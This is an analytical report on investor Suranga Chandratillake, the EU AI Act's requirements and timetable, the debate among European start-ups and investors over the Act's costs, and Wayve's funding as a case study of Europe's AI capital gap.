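# Suranga Chandratillake on the EU AI Act and European AI competitiveness

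## Chandratillake's career and the basics of the EU AI Act

Suranga Chandratillake is a technology entrepreneur and investor. He founded the video search company blinkx in 2004 and has been a partner at Balderton Capital, a London venture capital firm, since 2014. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, hoping that a few will grow very large. Several of the companies he has backed build artificial intelligence. Companies that sell AI in the European Union have to consider the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties according to the risk a system poses. He has discussed company-building, universities and government in interviews, but there is no known comment by him on the Act itself. His experience and financial interests matter when weighing his views on Europe's ability to compete.

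### From Autonomy to Balderton

Chandratillake studied computer science at Cambridge. He was an early employee of Autonomy Corporation, first as an engineer in its Cambridge research team and later as its chief technology officer for the United States, in San Francisco, according to his Balderton profile, *Suranga Chandratillake*. Autonomy sold software for searching e-mails, documents, recordings and other material that does not fit into the rows and columns of a database. By 2007 it had more than 16,000 customers, including Ford, the BBC and the US Department of Homeland Security, according to Autonomy's *Completion of Demerger* (2007).

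Blinkx began as an attempt to bring that technology to consumers. Its first product indexed the files on a Windows computer and grouped them into folders by context. Microsoft, Apple and Google soon caught up, helped by the operating systems and web indexes they already owned, and blinkx switched from desktop search to online video. It mostly supplied video search to other companies, such as Ask.com. Xconomy's *Blinkx Builds the World’s Largest Video Search Index*, based on an interview with Chandratillake in late 2010, reports that blinkx had indexed more than 35 million hours of video and had just finished its first profitable half-year. Blinkx (2012) described its software as listening to the clips it indexed, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's profile, *Suranga Chandratillake OBE FREng*, calls the company an AI video search engine.

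Chandratillake, now a venture capitalist, built blinkx without venture capital. The company was developed inside Autonomy, which spared it the usual early development costs. When it needed money in early 2007, none of the venture and private-equity investors it met seemed a good fit, he told Xconomy. On 22 May 2007 it floated instead on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, at 45 pence a share. The flotation valued blinkx at £125 million (about $247 million) and raised £25 million of new money, according to Blinkx's *Placing Price* (2007). *Blinkx’s IPO Grows The Company Valuation To $355 Million* (Chowdhry, 2007) gave a higher figure because the shares had then risen to 67.5 pence. Om.co's *Blinkx, finally serves its purpose* argued that the company had chased one hot market after another without gaining traction in any, and that the flotation served mainly to make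 Autonomy's executives rich.

The company's market value later peaked above $1 billion, though Balderton's profile doesn't say when. The profile also says Chandratillake was chief executive for eight years, which slightly overstates his tenure. Search Engine Journal's *blinkx Appoints New CEO* reported that blinkx hired Mark Opzoomer, a former head of Yahoo Europe, as chief executive while it was still a desktop search company. Chandratillake held the post by the time of the flotation and stepped down in mid-2012. By 25 July, Blinkx (2012) was calling him president and chief strategy officer. He explained in Xconomy's *Blinkx Reinvents Itself Again, Adapting to the Future of Video* (2012) that much of the job had become continuing and refining, which he found harder to get excited about.

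He joined Balderton in January 2014, returning to London after ten years in Silicon Valley to help lead early-stage investments in online media and technology (FinSMEs, 2014). Under the arrangement in Blinkx's *Executive Notification* (2014), he at first stayed on at blinkx as chief strategy officer and executive director. From 2017 to 2024 he sat on the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British Prime Minister, according to London Tech Week's *Suranga Chandratillake*.

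### His stake in AI companies

A general partner in a venture firm helps raise a fund from outside investors, chooses companies to invest it in, and often sits on their boards until they are sold or go public. "It can take 10 years to know if you made the right decision," Chandratillake told Lewin (2023) in *Brunch with Balderton's Suranga*. He added that in the earliest rounds an investor can study the market and the product, but much of the decision depends on the people.

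Venture capital partners usually receive a share of their fund's profits, called carried interest. If Balderton follows this practice, Chandratillake makes money when the AI companies in its funds succeed, and a rule that raises their costs or delays their entry into a market could reduce his earnings. That is a good reason to check his claims about regulation against other evidence, but his views still deserve attention because he has first-hand experience of building a search company in both Britain and California.

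Balderton's list of his investments includes these AI companies:

- Wayve, which develops software for self-driving vehicles. Balderton invested in its Series A, usually a company's first large venture round, in 2019.
- Healx, a Cambridge company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases (2018).
- Tessian, which used machine learning to stop staff losing data by e-mail (2018). Proofpoint bought it in 2023.
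- ComplyAdvantage, which sells an AI-driven database for spotting money laundering (2016).
- Magic Pony Technology, which applied machine learning to images and video (2015). Twitter bought it a year later.

The profile lists him as a board member of Wayve and Healx. It also includes a few deals from before he arrived, such as a 2012 investment in the computer-vision company MiiM, so he did not choose every company on it.

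In May 2026 Balderton also led a $30 million round for Geordie AI, a London start-up that sells companies a security and governance platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Kahn (2026), in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*, put the company's value at about $180 million. Nothing ties the deal to Chandratillake personally. But stricter rules could well increase demand for a product like Geordie's, so a venture firm would not necessarily lose from them.

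### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the law firm Cooley, it covers companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a London start-up with customers in Germany has to comply despite Brexit. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties.

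The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk, with examples. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. High-risk systems are the next level and carry the heaviest duties. Systems such as chatbots and image generators mainly face transparency rules, which require that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. Most other AI faces no specific requirements.

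A system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be used in one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, for example to sort CVs, score exams or judge loan applications. Or it may be a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that already falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. A provider can avoid the high-risk label for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm if it documents its reasoning and registers the system. Since July 2026, the definition of a safety component has excluded AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger someone.

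The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars, which matters for Wayve. Motor vehicles are among the products in Section B of Annex I, for which the EU is instead to write corresponding requirements into each sector's safety law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved machinery into the same section. It also lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in Section B products before they go on sale.

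### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

A company that sells CV-sorting software, for example, must identify how the system could harm applicants, such as by marking down women, and reduce those risks. It must ensure that its training and test data meet quality criteria, and check the data for bias. It may use sensitive personal information for this check, under strict safeguards, if no other data will do. The software must keep logs, be suitably accurate and secure, and come with instructions that recruiters can follow. A person must be able to oversee and overrule it.

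Much of the burden is paperwork. The company must write technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies, and run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product. The product then goes through a conformity assessment, a formal check against all these requirements. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, so the CV company would do the check itself. It must also register the product in an EU database, monitor its performance once customers are using it, and report serious incidents. Mills (2026) noted in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the 2026 amendments left the obligations on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged.

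Technical standards are meant to turn these general duties into steps that an engineer can follow. If a provider meets an official standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for the standards, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

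### General-purpose models

A separate chapter governs general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. These include the large language models behind chatbots, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. The Council and the Parliament added this chapter, which was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Providers must supply technical documentation and show how they respect copyright, according to AI CERTs. They must also publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Following a voluntary code of practice is one way to comply, but it does not give providers the legal presumption of compliance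 that following an official standard does.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission, which is the only enforcer for these models, has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act allow it to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

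The 2026 amendments also widened the remit of the AI Office, the Commission department that does this work. With some exceptions, it now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the system. For those systems, it can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties. National authorities generally supervise start-ups that build their products on another company's model.

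### Fines and relief for small companies

INNOQ's *Article 99* lists the Act's three maximum fines for AI systems. Banned practices carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones, broadly those with fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover.

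A start-up with a turnover of €20 million that breaches a high-risk duty can be fined at most €600,000, whereas the rule for large companies would allow €15 million. The 2026 law extended the lower ceiling, except for banned practices, to "small mid-caps", firms that are too large to count as small or medium-sized but have fewer than 750 staff. The amended text is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

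Both groups may also submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, and they get priority in any EU-level regulatory sandbox, which lets firms test a system under supervision before launch. Start-ups and other small firms can use a simplified quality management system, which was originally open only to the very smallest companies. Firms with partner or linked enterprises cannot use the simplified system, but a venture fund's minority stake does not normally count as such a link under the EU's definition of a small firm.

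### The timetable in December 2026

The duties for Annex III systems should have started on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The EU postponed both in the July 2026 law. Its stated reasons were that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, which together had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Summaries from before that change therefore give the wrong dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the current ones:

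| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; duty to promote staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in force, including those on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for older generators to mark synthetic content |
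| 2 August 2027 | Each member state to have a regulatory sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A start-up selling recruitment software still has a year before the main obligations apply. No provider has yet had to meet them, so any figure for their cost to European companies is either a forecast or the cost of preparing early.

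## The EU AI Act: what he, his firm and other investors have said

Chandratillake has made no known public statement on the EU AI Act, AI safety or the regulation of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). His work as an investor is not evidence of his opinion, because European investors disagree about the Act. Some asked the EU to pause it in 2025, while others argued that start-ups have bigger problems. His own firm has mostly explained the law to founders without taking a side.

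### His nearest remarks

Chandratillake came closest to the subject in January 2023, when Lewin asked him whether Britain would really regulate more nimbly after Brexit. He replied that, in his experience, the government "moves incredibly slowly" and then "changes things overnight". He found this frustrating but thought the government was moving.

On 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force, Balderton released an episode of its podcast, *What's Next*, in which Chandratillake interviewed May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer. The episode's description includes the question of how businesses can use generative AI in "a secure and compliant manner" but does not mention the Act. A month earlier, Balderton had released an episode on AI safety with Baroness Joanna Shields, who helped lead large social media platforms in their early days. The description does not name the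 interviewer, so it is unclear whether Chandratillake conducted the interview.

Later in August 2024, Sraders (2024) asked him in *Where it's hard to invest for VCs right now* where venture firms struggle to invest. He chose AI companies between Series A and Series C. He said seed investments, which come before Series A, are relatively easy because they depend on the technology and the people. Companies at the later growth stage have working products and fairly clear business models. In between, in his view, it is hard to invest $10 million to $30 million because valuations are high and an investor often cannot tell whether sales reflect lasting demand or customers experimenting. These are all commercial risks, but the question was not about regulation, so his answer does not show that he considers the Act unimportant.

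He most recently commented on Europe's prospects when Balderton launched "Built in Europe", an advertising campaign for the continent's technology companies, on 1 June 2026. In Balderton's *Revolut, Mistral AI, Wayve and more than 100 other European founders*, he complained that the narrative had been "stuck on all the things that need to change", but did not say which changes he meant. He said the campaign aimed to move the conversation "from potential to proof", a line that The Next Web (2026) also reported. Balderton writes in *The story behind 'Built in Europe'* that it supports people who push for better conditions for entrepreneurs, but does not want their efforts to overshadow the companies that are already succeeding.

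### What Balderton tells founders

Balderton's *Founder's Guide to AI Policy and Regulation* deals with the Act directly. Its EU chapter has at least two versions, both undated. The earlier one seems to come from autumn 2024, since it lists a draft code of practice as due that November. The later one covers events of February 2025 and gives May as the expected date for the final code.

Both versions say the EU moved early because it hoped to set a global "gold standard" for AI rules and benefit economically from being first. They attribute the difficulty of growing a start-up in Europe to cautious investors, not the Act, and put private AI investment in the United States at nearly eight times the EU's. However, they warn that the Act, data protection law and consumer law together form a "complex web" of requirements.

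The guide gives practical advice on the Act's reach beyond the EU and warns founders to keep watching for new guidance and deadlines. In it, Agata Hidalgo of France Digitale, a French start-up association, points out that only a few "traditional" machine-learning systems count as high-risk, and that a company may be able to show that its own product does not. The guide could mislead a founder in Wayve's position, because it gives cars as an example of products whose AI safety components are high-risk without explaining that the EU will apply the corresponding requirements through vehicle law. Its start dates for the high-risk duties are also outdated.

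The versions differ mainly in their outlook. In the earlier one, Balderton reported one opinion that founders could specialise and grow within the EU's system, and an opposing one that the Act's perceived complexity might delay product launches. It concluded that it was "too early to tell" what the Act would mean in practice for AI start-ups. In the later version, Balderton drops this passage and predicts that the EU will streamline its digital rules, including the Act, citing growing concern that overlapping laws could discourage small companies from starting up or expanding in the EU.

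The later version also leaves out the AI Liability Directive, a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, and adds InvestAI, the Commission's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Most of these edits follow a change of policy in Brussels, so they are weak evidence that Balderton itself had turned against the Act.

Elodie Broad, the firm's head of impact, gave a warmer account of regulation in a companion article (Broad, 2026). The article is dated July 2026 on Balderton's website, but she says the guide launched "this month", so she probably wrote it in 2024. She expects regulation to be "playing catch-up" with technology almost always, and advises founders to build responsibly from the first day. She considers existing frameworks for responsible AI abstract, whereas she thinks the first wave of regulation gives founders specific boundaries.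 A company with high standards should therefore find compliance easier, and she calls responsible AI a source of strategic advantage.

Broad recommends stating a clear intention to limit harm, setting aside time to consider unintended uses, disclosing safety tests and limitations, and keeping a record of decisions. The last two resemble what the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. Ben Lyons of the security company Darktrace, which Balderton backed, adds in the article that making a product compliant from the start is much easier than reworking it later. That is plausible for a company that knows which rules it will face, but the advice helps less when the technical standards are missing, as most still were in October 2026.

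### The 2022 survey of start-ups and investors

The argument that the Act will damage European start-ups rests partly on a survey conducted before the law was final. Seven European AI associations and initiatives jointly produced Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) and used its foreword to press for changes to the draft. Between mid-October and mid-November 2022, they surveyed 113 AI start-ups in Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, as well as 15 venture capital firms.

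In the survey, 73% of the venture firms, which means 11 out of 15, expected the Act to reduce the competitiveness of European AI start-ups. (The organisers list 14 answers to this question, but no whole number out of 14 comes to 73%.) Only 60% of the firms had looked at the Act beforehand, and those only superficially. The survey shows that some investors were worried, but it had few respondents and many of them barely knew the draft, so it cannot show how widespread the worry was among European investors or whether it was justified.

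The start-up sample is larger, and between 33% and 50% of its companies thought their main product would count as high-risk. The Commission had assumed 5% to 15%, but its estimate covered all AI systems, most of which do routine work. The start-ups were also classifying themselves under a draft of the Act, and some may qualify for the exemption in the final version. Even so, a venture investor's portfolio looks more like the survey's sample than like AI as a whole, so the share of high-risk products in it could well exceed 15%.

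The survey also found that 45% of the start-ups considered their system general-purpose, and warned that they would face rules written with the largest American companies in mind. That figure is now a poor guide to how many would face those rules, because the final Act places the duties on the provider of the underlying model. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model usually does not have them.

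About half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow their AI development, and around 16% expected it to help their business. The share considering leaving the EU or giving up AI is 16% in the survey's summary but around 12% in its detailed results. These companies were only considering such steps, and they were answering a question about a law they hoped to change.

Investors told the organisers that high-risk start-ups would become less attractive and that some money would move to low-risk products, to companies without AI, or out of Europe. One German venture firm thought that high-risk products "might get no funding at all". There has been no general flight of capital since then, and European AI funding reached a record $21.8 billion in 2025 (Pärson, 2026, *Europe has the talent and funding to win at AI*). The prediction about high-risk start-ups remains untested, because that total does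 not separate high-risk products from the rest and investors may be giving little weight to duties that have not yet begun.

### The call for a pause in 2025

By June 2025 the Act was law, and start-ups and investors were asking the EU to pause its rollout. Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted an open letter shortly after Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had demanded a pause. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) published the letter on 30 June. Close to 30 industry leaders supported it, including Anton Osika of Lovable, which makes software that writes code; Steffen Tjerrild of the AI video company Synthesia; and two investors, Harry Stebbings of 20VC and Judith Dada of Visionaries Club.

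Sifted names fewer than a third of the signatories. Neither Chandratillake nor Balderton is among them, but it is unclear from the article whether either signed. Fredrik Hjelm, the chief executive of the scooter company Voi, did sign. Balderton is an investor in Voi, but that does not commit the firm to his position. A year later Hjelm appeared in Balderton's campaign, where he encouraged people to start companies in Europe and said that politicians were beginning to give their support.

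The letter's supporters argued that compliance would hurt small companies most. Julia Elf, who co-founded the new company Elfcare with Schildt, told Sifted that start-ups might move away and investors might avoid European companies, while large companies could afford the lawyers. The result would be less innovation and more concentration. Compliance could plausibly burden small companies more, because much of the work of documenting and testing a product is the same whatever the company's size. Hub France IA had noted in 2022 that large companies often already have the quality management systems that the Act demands. Gabriele Mazzini, who drafted the Act, has since conceded that costs "could be prohibitive" for start-ups and smaller AI companies, in an interview with the venture firm Brighteye titled *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*.

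The 2022 survey's organisers thought exceptions for small companies were little use, because a start-up hopes to outgrow them and would then have to redo the work. That objection is weaker now that much of the Act's relief extends to companies with fewer than 750 staff, a size few venture-backed companies reach in their first years.

Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, complained instead that without a common baseline, each member state would interpret and enforce the rules in its own way, fragmenting the single market. This is a reason to finish the standards and guidance before enforcement begins, but not to abandon a common European law. If the EU repealed the Act and member states wrote their own laws, Synthesia could face the same divergence.

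The Startup Coalition, a British lobby group, said in Balderton's guide that it hoped the Act would bring some stability. But its executive director, Dom Hallas, later told Sifted that the Act's structure would serve only as "an anchor weighing down AI startups".

The EU later postponed the high-risk duties but not the rules for general-purpose models, so the signatories got part of what they wanted. The EU's reasons for the delay support the letter's practical point that the law was not ready to apply, but the delay does not show whether the duties will be harmful once they apply.

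### Whether other obstacles matter more

A month before the letter, another European venture investor, Sten Tamkivi, a partner at Plural, took the opposite side. He wrote *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (Uuk and Tamkivi, 2025) with Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI. They accepted that bureaucracy holds European start-ups back but called this a separate problem from AI regulation. For instance, a founder expanding from Estonia to Spain has to deal with different company, tax and employment rules whether or not the product uses AI, and delaying the Act would not change those rules.

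The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, agrees that fragmented markets are a serious obstacle and adds two others, too little funding and dependence on infrastructure from outside the EU. It warns that if Europe loosens its rules, it could lose its influence over how others regulate AI without becoming any less dependent. Pärson, a partner at the venture firm Northzone, also thinks Europe must first break free of the Magnificent Seven, the largest American technology companies. Green (2026), in *Europe has produced tech champions*, says the lack of a deep pool of private finance holds back growth.

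Hub France IA reported that the EU received only 6% of global investment in AI start-ups in 2021, against 53% for the United States. The Commission only proposed the Act in April of that year, so the Act cannot have caused much of that gap. It could still widen the gap, because a company that already struggles to raise money is less able to absorb the extra cost of regulation.

The Act's defenders also make an economic case for it. The European Commission says that the risks of some AI systems create legal uncertainty and could slow the uptake of AI, which would leave European suppliers with fewer customers. In April 2026 Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs and migration, denied that European regulation stifles innovation. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) explained that Europe hopes a stable set of rules, consistent across member states, will attract investment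 even if they are more restrictive.

Consistent rules benefit a company that would otherwise have to follow 27 national laws. It was harder to claim that the rules were stable, since the EU changed the Act's timetable and some of its terms three months after Brunner spoke. A start-up that had paid to be ready for August 2026 had spent the money early, while a competitor that waited had sixteen more months to prepare. Enforcement had also begun unevenly. In both versions of Balderton's guide, only three of the nine member states listed had designated an authority to enforce the Act.

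The Act is also one of several laws that an AI company must follow. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) examined it alongside laws on personal data, data sharing and cybersecurity. They concluded that each law is well targeted on its own but that together they create significant complexity. This gives some support to both camps, since the start-ups have good reason to complain about the burden, but pausing a single law would remove only part of it.

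### What compliance costs

The dispute would be easier to settle with figures for what companies have actually spent. The 2022 survey asked for estimates and received 63. Half fell between €160,000 and €330,000 per company, the range that the organisers took from the EU's own impact assessment, and nearly 20% were higher. The survey was meant to alarm policymakers, but its estimates broadly matched the official figure. The difficulty for the start-ups was finding the money. A French company with four employees said it could not estimate the cost because it had nobody responsible for quality management. A German company that builds many different AI products for clients feared it would have to repeat the assessment for each one.

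The estimated cost is roughly 2% to 4% of a $10 million round, the smallest investment Chandratillake mentioned, and 16% to 33% of the total funding of a company that has raised €1 million. If the estimates are right, the Act would be a nuisance for most companies at Series A and a serious obstacle for some earlier-stage ones, particularly those selling medical or recruitment software.

There is no known measured figure from 2025 or 2026 for what a European start-up has spent on the high-risk duties. The supporters of the pause letter told Sifted that compliance was costly but gave no figure, and Mazzini said costs could be prohibitive. Providers of general-purpose models already have compliance costs, but few start-ups train such models.

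## Wayve: capital and talent for a European AI company

Investors who defend the Act often argue that a shortage of growth capital holds back Europe's AI companies more than regulation does. Wayve, the self-driving company, is a good test of that argument. Its funding is well documented, and the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars, so the law can explain little of the company's history. Chandratillake has repeatedly presented Wayve as an example of European strength.

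### How the system learns to drive

Alex Kendall and Amar Shah founded Wayve in 2017 while they were doctoral students at Cambridge. The traditional approach to self-driving combines AI with high-definition maps and hand-written rules. Wayve uses end-to-end learning, in which a neural network turns a car's sensor data directly into driving decisions. The network learns how to handle roundabouts, for example, from driving data rather than from rules written by engineers.

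Kendall told Balderton in an interview that in 2018 Wayve used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to teach a car to follow a lane. By spring 2019 a Wayve car could drive on streets that were new to it, using cameras and a basic sat-nav.

In Balderton's 2019 announcement *Wayve secures $20M Series A to facilitate self-driving car trials in London* (dated April 2024 on the firm's website), Chandratillake argued that Wayve's approach was close to how people learn. He said the average person learns to drive in 50 hours, mostly by sight, and can then drive around the world despite different laws and customs. He thought a system that learned in a similar way would suit a global market.

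His point about new places has held up well. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform* (2026) reports that in 2025 Wayve tested a single model in more than 500 cities without adjusting it to any of them, and that it had no earlier local data in 219. The comparison with a learner driver is weaker, because Wayve trained the underlying model on data from more than 70 countries, far more than 50 hours of lessons, and a learner already has years of experience of how people and objects move. Shah hinted at the difference in the 2019 announcement, when he contrasted the human brain's millions of years of evolution with a few decades of computing.

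In May 2024 Chandratillake went further and said the approach had proven "faster, safer and at less cost" than those of first-generation competitors. The safety claim goes beyond the evidence. Wayve's account of the 500-city tour gives no figures for crashes or for how often a person had to take over. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, offers paid rides in about a dozen cities and also uses end-to-end learning, but keeps maps and coded rules because it considers them necessary for safety, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026).

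It is also hard to tell why an end-to-end system made a particular decision. Eiichi Akashi, technology chief of Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's software, called it the "most advanced" system but "difficult to peer into". Wayve's engineers reply that hand-written rules fail in very unusual situations because nobody can foresee them all. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, said end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop and deploy, but he would not call either approach safer.

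### Four funding rounds

Wayve has raised most of its money in four rounds:

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Series A | $20 million | Eclipse Ventures |
| January 2022 | Series B | $200 million | Eclipse Ventures |
| May 2024 | Series C | $1.05 billion | SoftBank |
| February 2026 | Series D | $1.2 billion | Eclipse, Balderton and SoftBank Vision Fund 2 |

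Balderton's website gives conflicting accounts of when the firm invested in Wayve's Series A and whether it led the round. The introduction to the Kendall interview says Balderton led the Series A in 2019. Balderton's *Wayve and Uber partner to accelerate the future of automated driving* says it first invested "at Series A back in 2017". Its 2019 announcement says Eclipse, a Californian firm, led the round and Balderton took part.

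The 2019 announcement is right. Hidalgo's *Eclipse leads $20m series-A for Wayve* (2019) reported the deal at the time and named Eclipse as the leader. The University of Cambridge's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London* lists Balderton separately from the existing investors (Compound, Fly Ventures and firstminute capital). firstminute capital's *Wayve Achieves Historic $1.05 Billion Series C Funding* describes firstminute as the only British seed fund to have backed Wayve, which makes a Balderton investment in 2017 unlikely. Only Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Eclipse Ventures on Wayve’s US$1.05 Billion Series C* (2024) hints at a shared lead, by calling Eclipse "a lead investor" in the first two rounds. Eclipse's *Accelerating Autonomous Vehicles with Embodied AI* says that Eclipse led both.

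Balderton's team first met Kendall in his Cambridge student room in 2015, four years before it invested. But a Silicon Valley firm led Wayve's first large round, which no European self-driving company had managed before, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement.

Nvidia also joined the Series C as a new investor, and Microsoft invested again. Chandratillake called the round "the single largest ever into an European AI company" in Balderton's *Wayve Raises Over $1 Billion to develop embodied AI products*. He also called Wayve "a singularly important company for Europe", because he expected AI that acts in the physical world to be the next big frontier. Prakash (2024), in *British Microsoft-backed self-driving startup Wayve raises $1 billion*, also reported that the round was a European record.

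The record no longer stands. Young (2026) reports in *Start-ups raise record $17bn but British money misses the party* that Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company in London that uses AI to design drugs, raised $2.1 billion in the first half of 2026. Wayve's Series D was also larger than its Series C.

The Series D valued Wayve at $8.6 billion. The $1.5 billion in Wayve's headline includes further money that Uber promised if the company reaches agreed milestones. Claims Journal's total of $2.8 billion raised by July 2026 probably includes that conditional money, since Verdict put the total at just over $1.3 billion after the 2024 round.

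Chandratillake said in February 2026 that Wayve had begun in "a tiny lab in Cambridge" and now represented "the very best of European innovation". He also credited it with "real-world deployment at scale", which was premature. Wayve had not yet started its robotaxi trials with Uber, and consumers could not expect to buy a car with its software until 2027.

The company has since moved closer to that description. In September 2026 it began carrying Uber passengers in London, although a driver stays on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*). Mercedes-Benz agreed the same month to put Wayve's system into production cars within two years, according to *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026).

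### Who supplied the money

In *The Solution to Europe’s AI Problem Is Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson points out that hardly any of the money Wayve raised in 2024 came from Britain or the rest of Europe. Kendall told her, "We had to look offshore for that support." She thinks European start-ups can raise tens of millions of dollars fairly easily but struggle to raise hundreds of millions. She rejects the idea that regulation is to blame.

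Olson compares Wayve to DeepMind, the London AI company that sold itself to Google for $650 million after one of its investors urged it to accept. Wayve raised enough foreign capital to stay independent and keep its headquarters in London. Whether that counts as a European success depends on what Europe wants from its AI companies. Britain gets skilled jobs and a company that other firms can learn from, but much of any profit will go to shareholders in Japan and the United States. Chandratillake emphasizes where Wayve comes from and what it has built, while Olson objects to who owns it.

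The 2026 round partly addresses her point. Balderton was one of three lead investors, and the other British investors included Baillie Gifford, Schroders Capital and the state-owned British Business Bank. Two European carmakers, Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, also invested. But Wayve did not publish how much each investor put in, and the other two lead investors were American and Japanese.

That much British involvement is unusual. Young reports that British investors took part in only 16% of large British funding rounds in the first half of 2026. Business Quarter's *Foreign investors put nearly £10bn into UK growth companies* (2026) adds that AI companies accounted for 44% of the deals with foreign backing. *We Aren’t the Champions* (October 2026), from the British think tank Common Wealth, concludes that efforts to build up the country's start-ups will keep failing as long as its venture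 capital market is subordinate to America's.

Olson wants European pension funds to invest more in venture capital. She cites research by the London venture firm Atomico, which found that they put an average of 0.018% of their assets into it, against roughly 2% in the United States. American funds became much bolder after the government clarified in 1979 that they could judge risk across a whole portfolio instead of investment by investment. Europe cannot easily copy this, because each country sets its own pension policy. One of the new investors in Wayve's 2026 round was a Canadian pension fund, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

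### The gap with the United States

Investment in European start-ups is growing quickly but falling further behind investment in American ones. Atomico expects European technology start-ups of all kinds to raise $81 billion in 2026, 62% more than in 2025 and the second-highest total ever. American start-ups had already raised $450 billion by the end of September, 7.4 times as much as European ones. The ratio was 3.4 in 2017, according to Saillofest (2026) in *L'écart d'investissement dans les start-ups technologiques se creuse*.

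For AI alone, the latest full-year comparison is in Dealroom's *State of AI in Europe* (2026), which the data company produced with the technology investor Prosus. It covers venture funding in 2025:

| Stage of company | Europe | United States | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $3.6 billion | $4.9 billion | 1.4 times |
| Breakout (middle rounds) | $6.6 billion | $18.1 billion | 2.7 times |
| Late | $11.6 billion | $141 billion | 12 times |
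| Total | $21.8 billion | $164 billion | 7.5 times |

(Dealroom's summary puts the late-stage lead at nine times, but its own figures give twelve.)

A few enormous rounds account for part of the late-stage gap. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was nearly twice what all of Europe's AI start-ups raised that year. Subtracting all $40 billion from the American total would still leave a late-stage lead of almost nine to one.

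This pattern fits Olson's explanation better than one based on regulation. Early investors know their companies will have to comply with the Act as they grow, so a law that seriously frightened investors should reduce early funding too. Yet Europe comes closest to the United States at that stage. Regulation could still do some harm later, when a company sells in more countries and has more rules to comply with. Dealroom blames both a shortage of capital and "friction", and asks for more pension money and simpler digital rules. Prosus, as an investor, would benefit from both.

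British AI companies raised a record $12.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Young, nearly three-quarters of all British start-up funding. But late-stage deals made up 68% of start-up funding across all sectors, up from 42% a year earlier, and established growth companies in the middle found it harder to raise money. Two years before, Chandratillake had named a similar stage, between Series A and Series C, as the hardest for AI investors.

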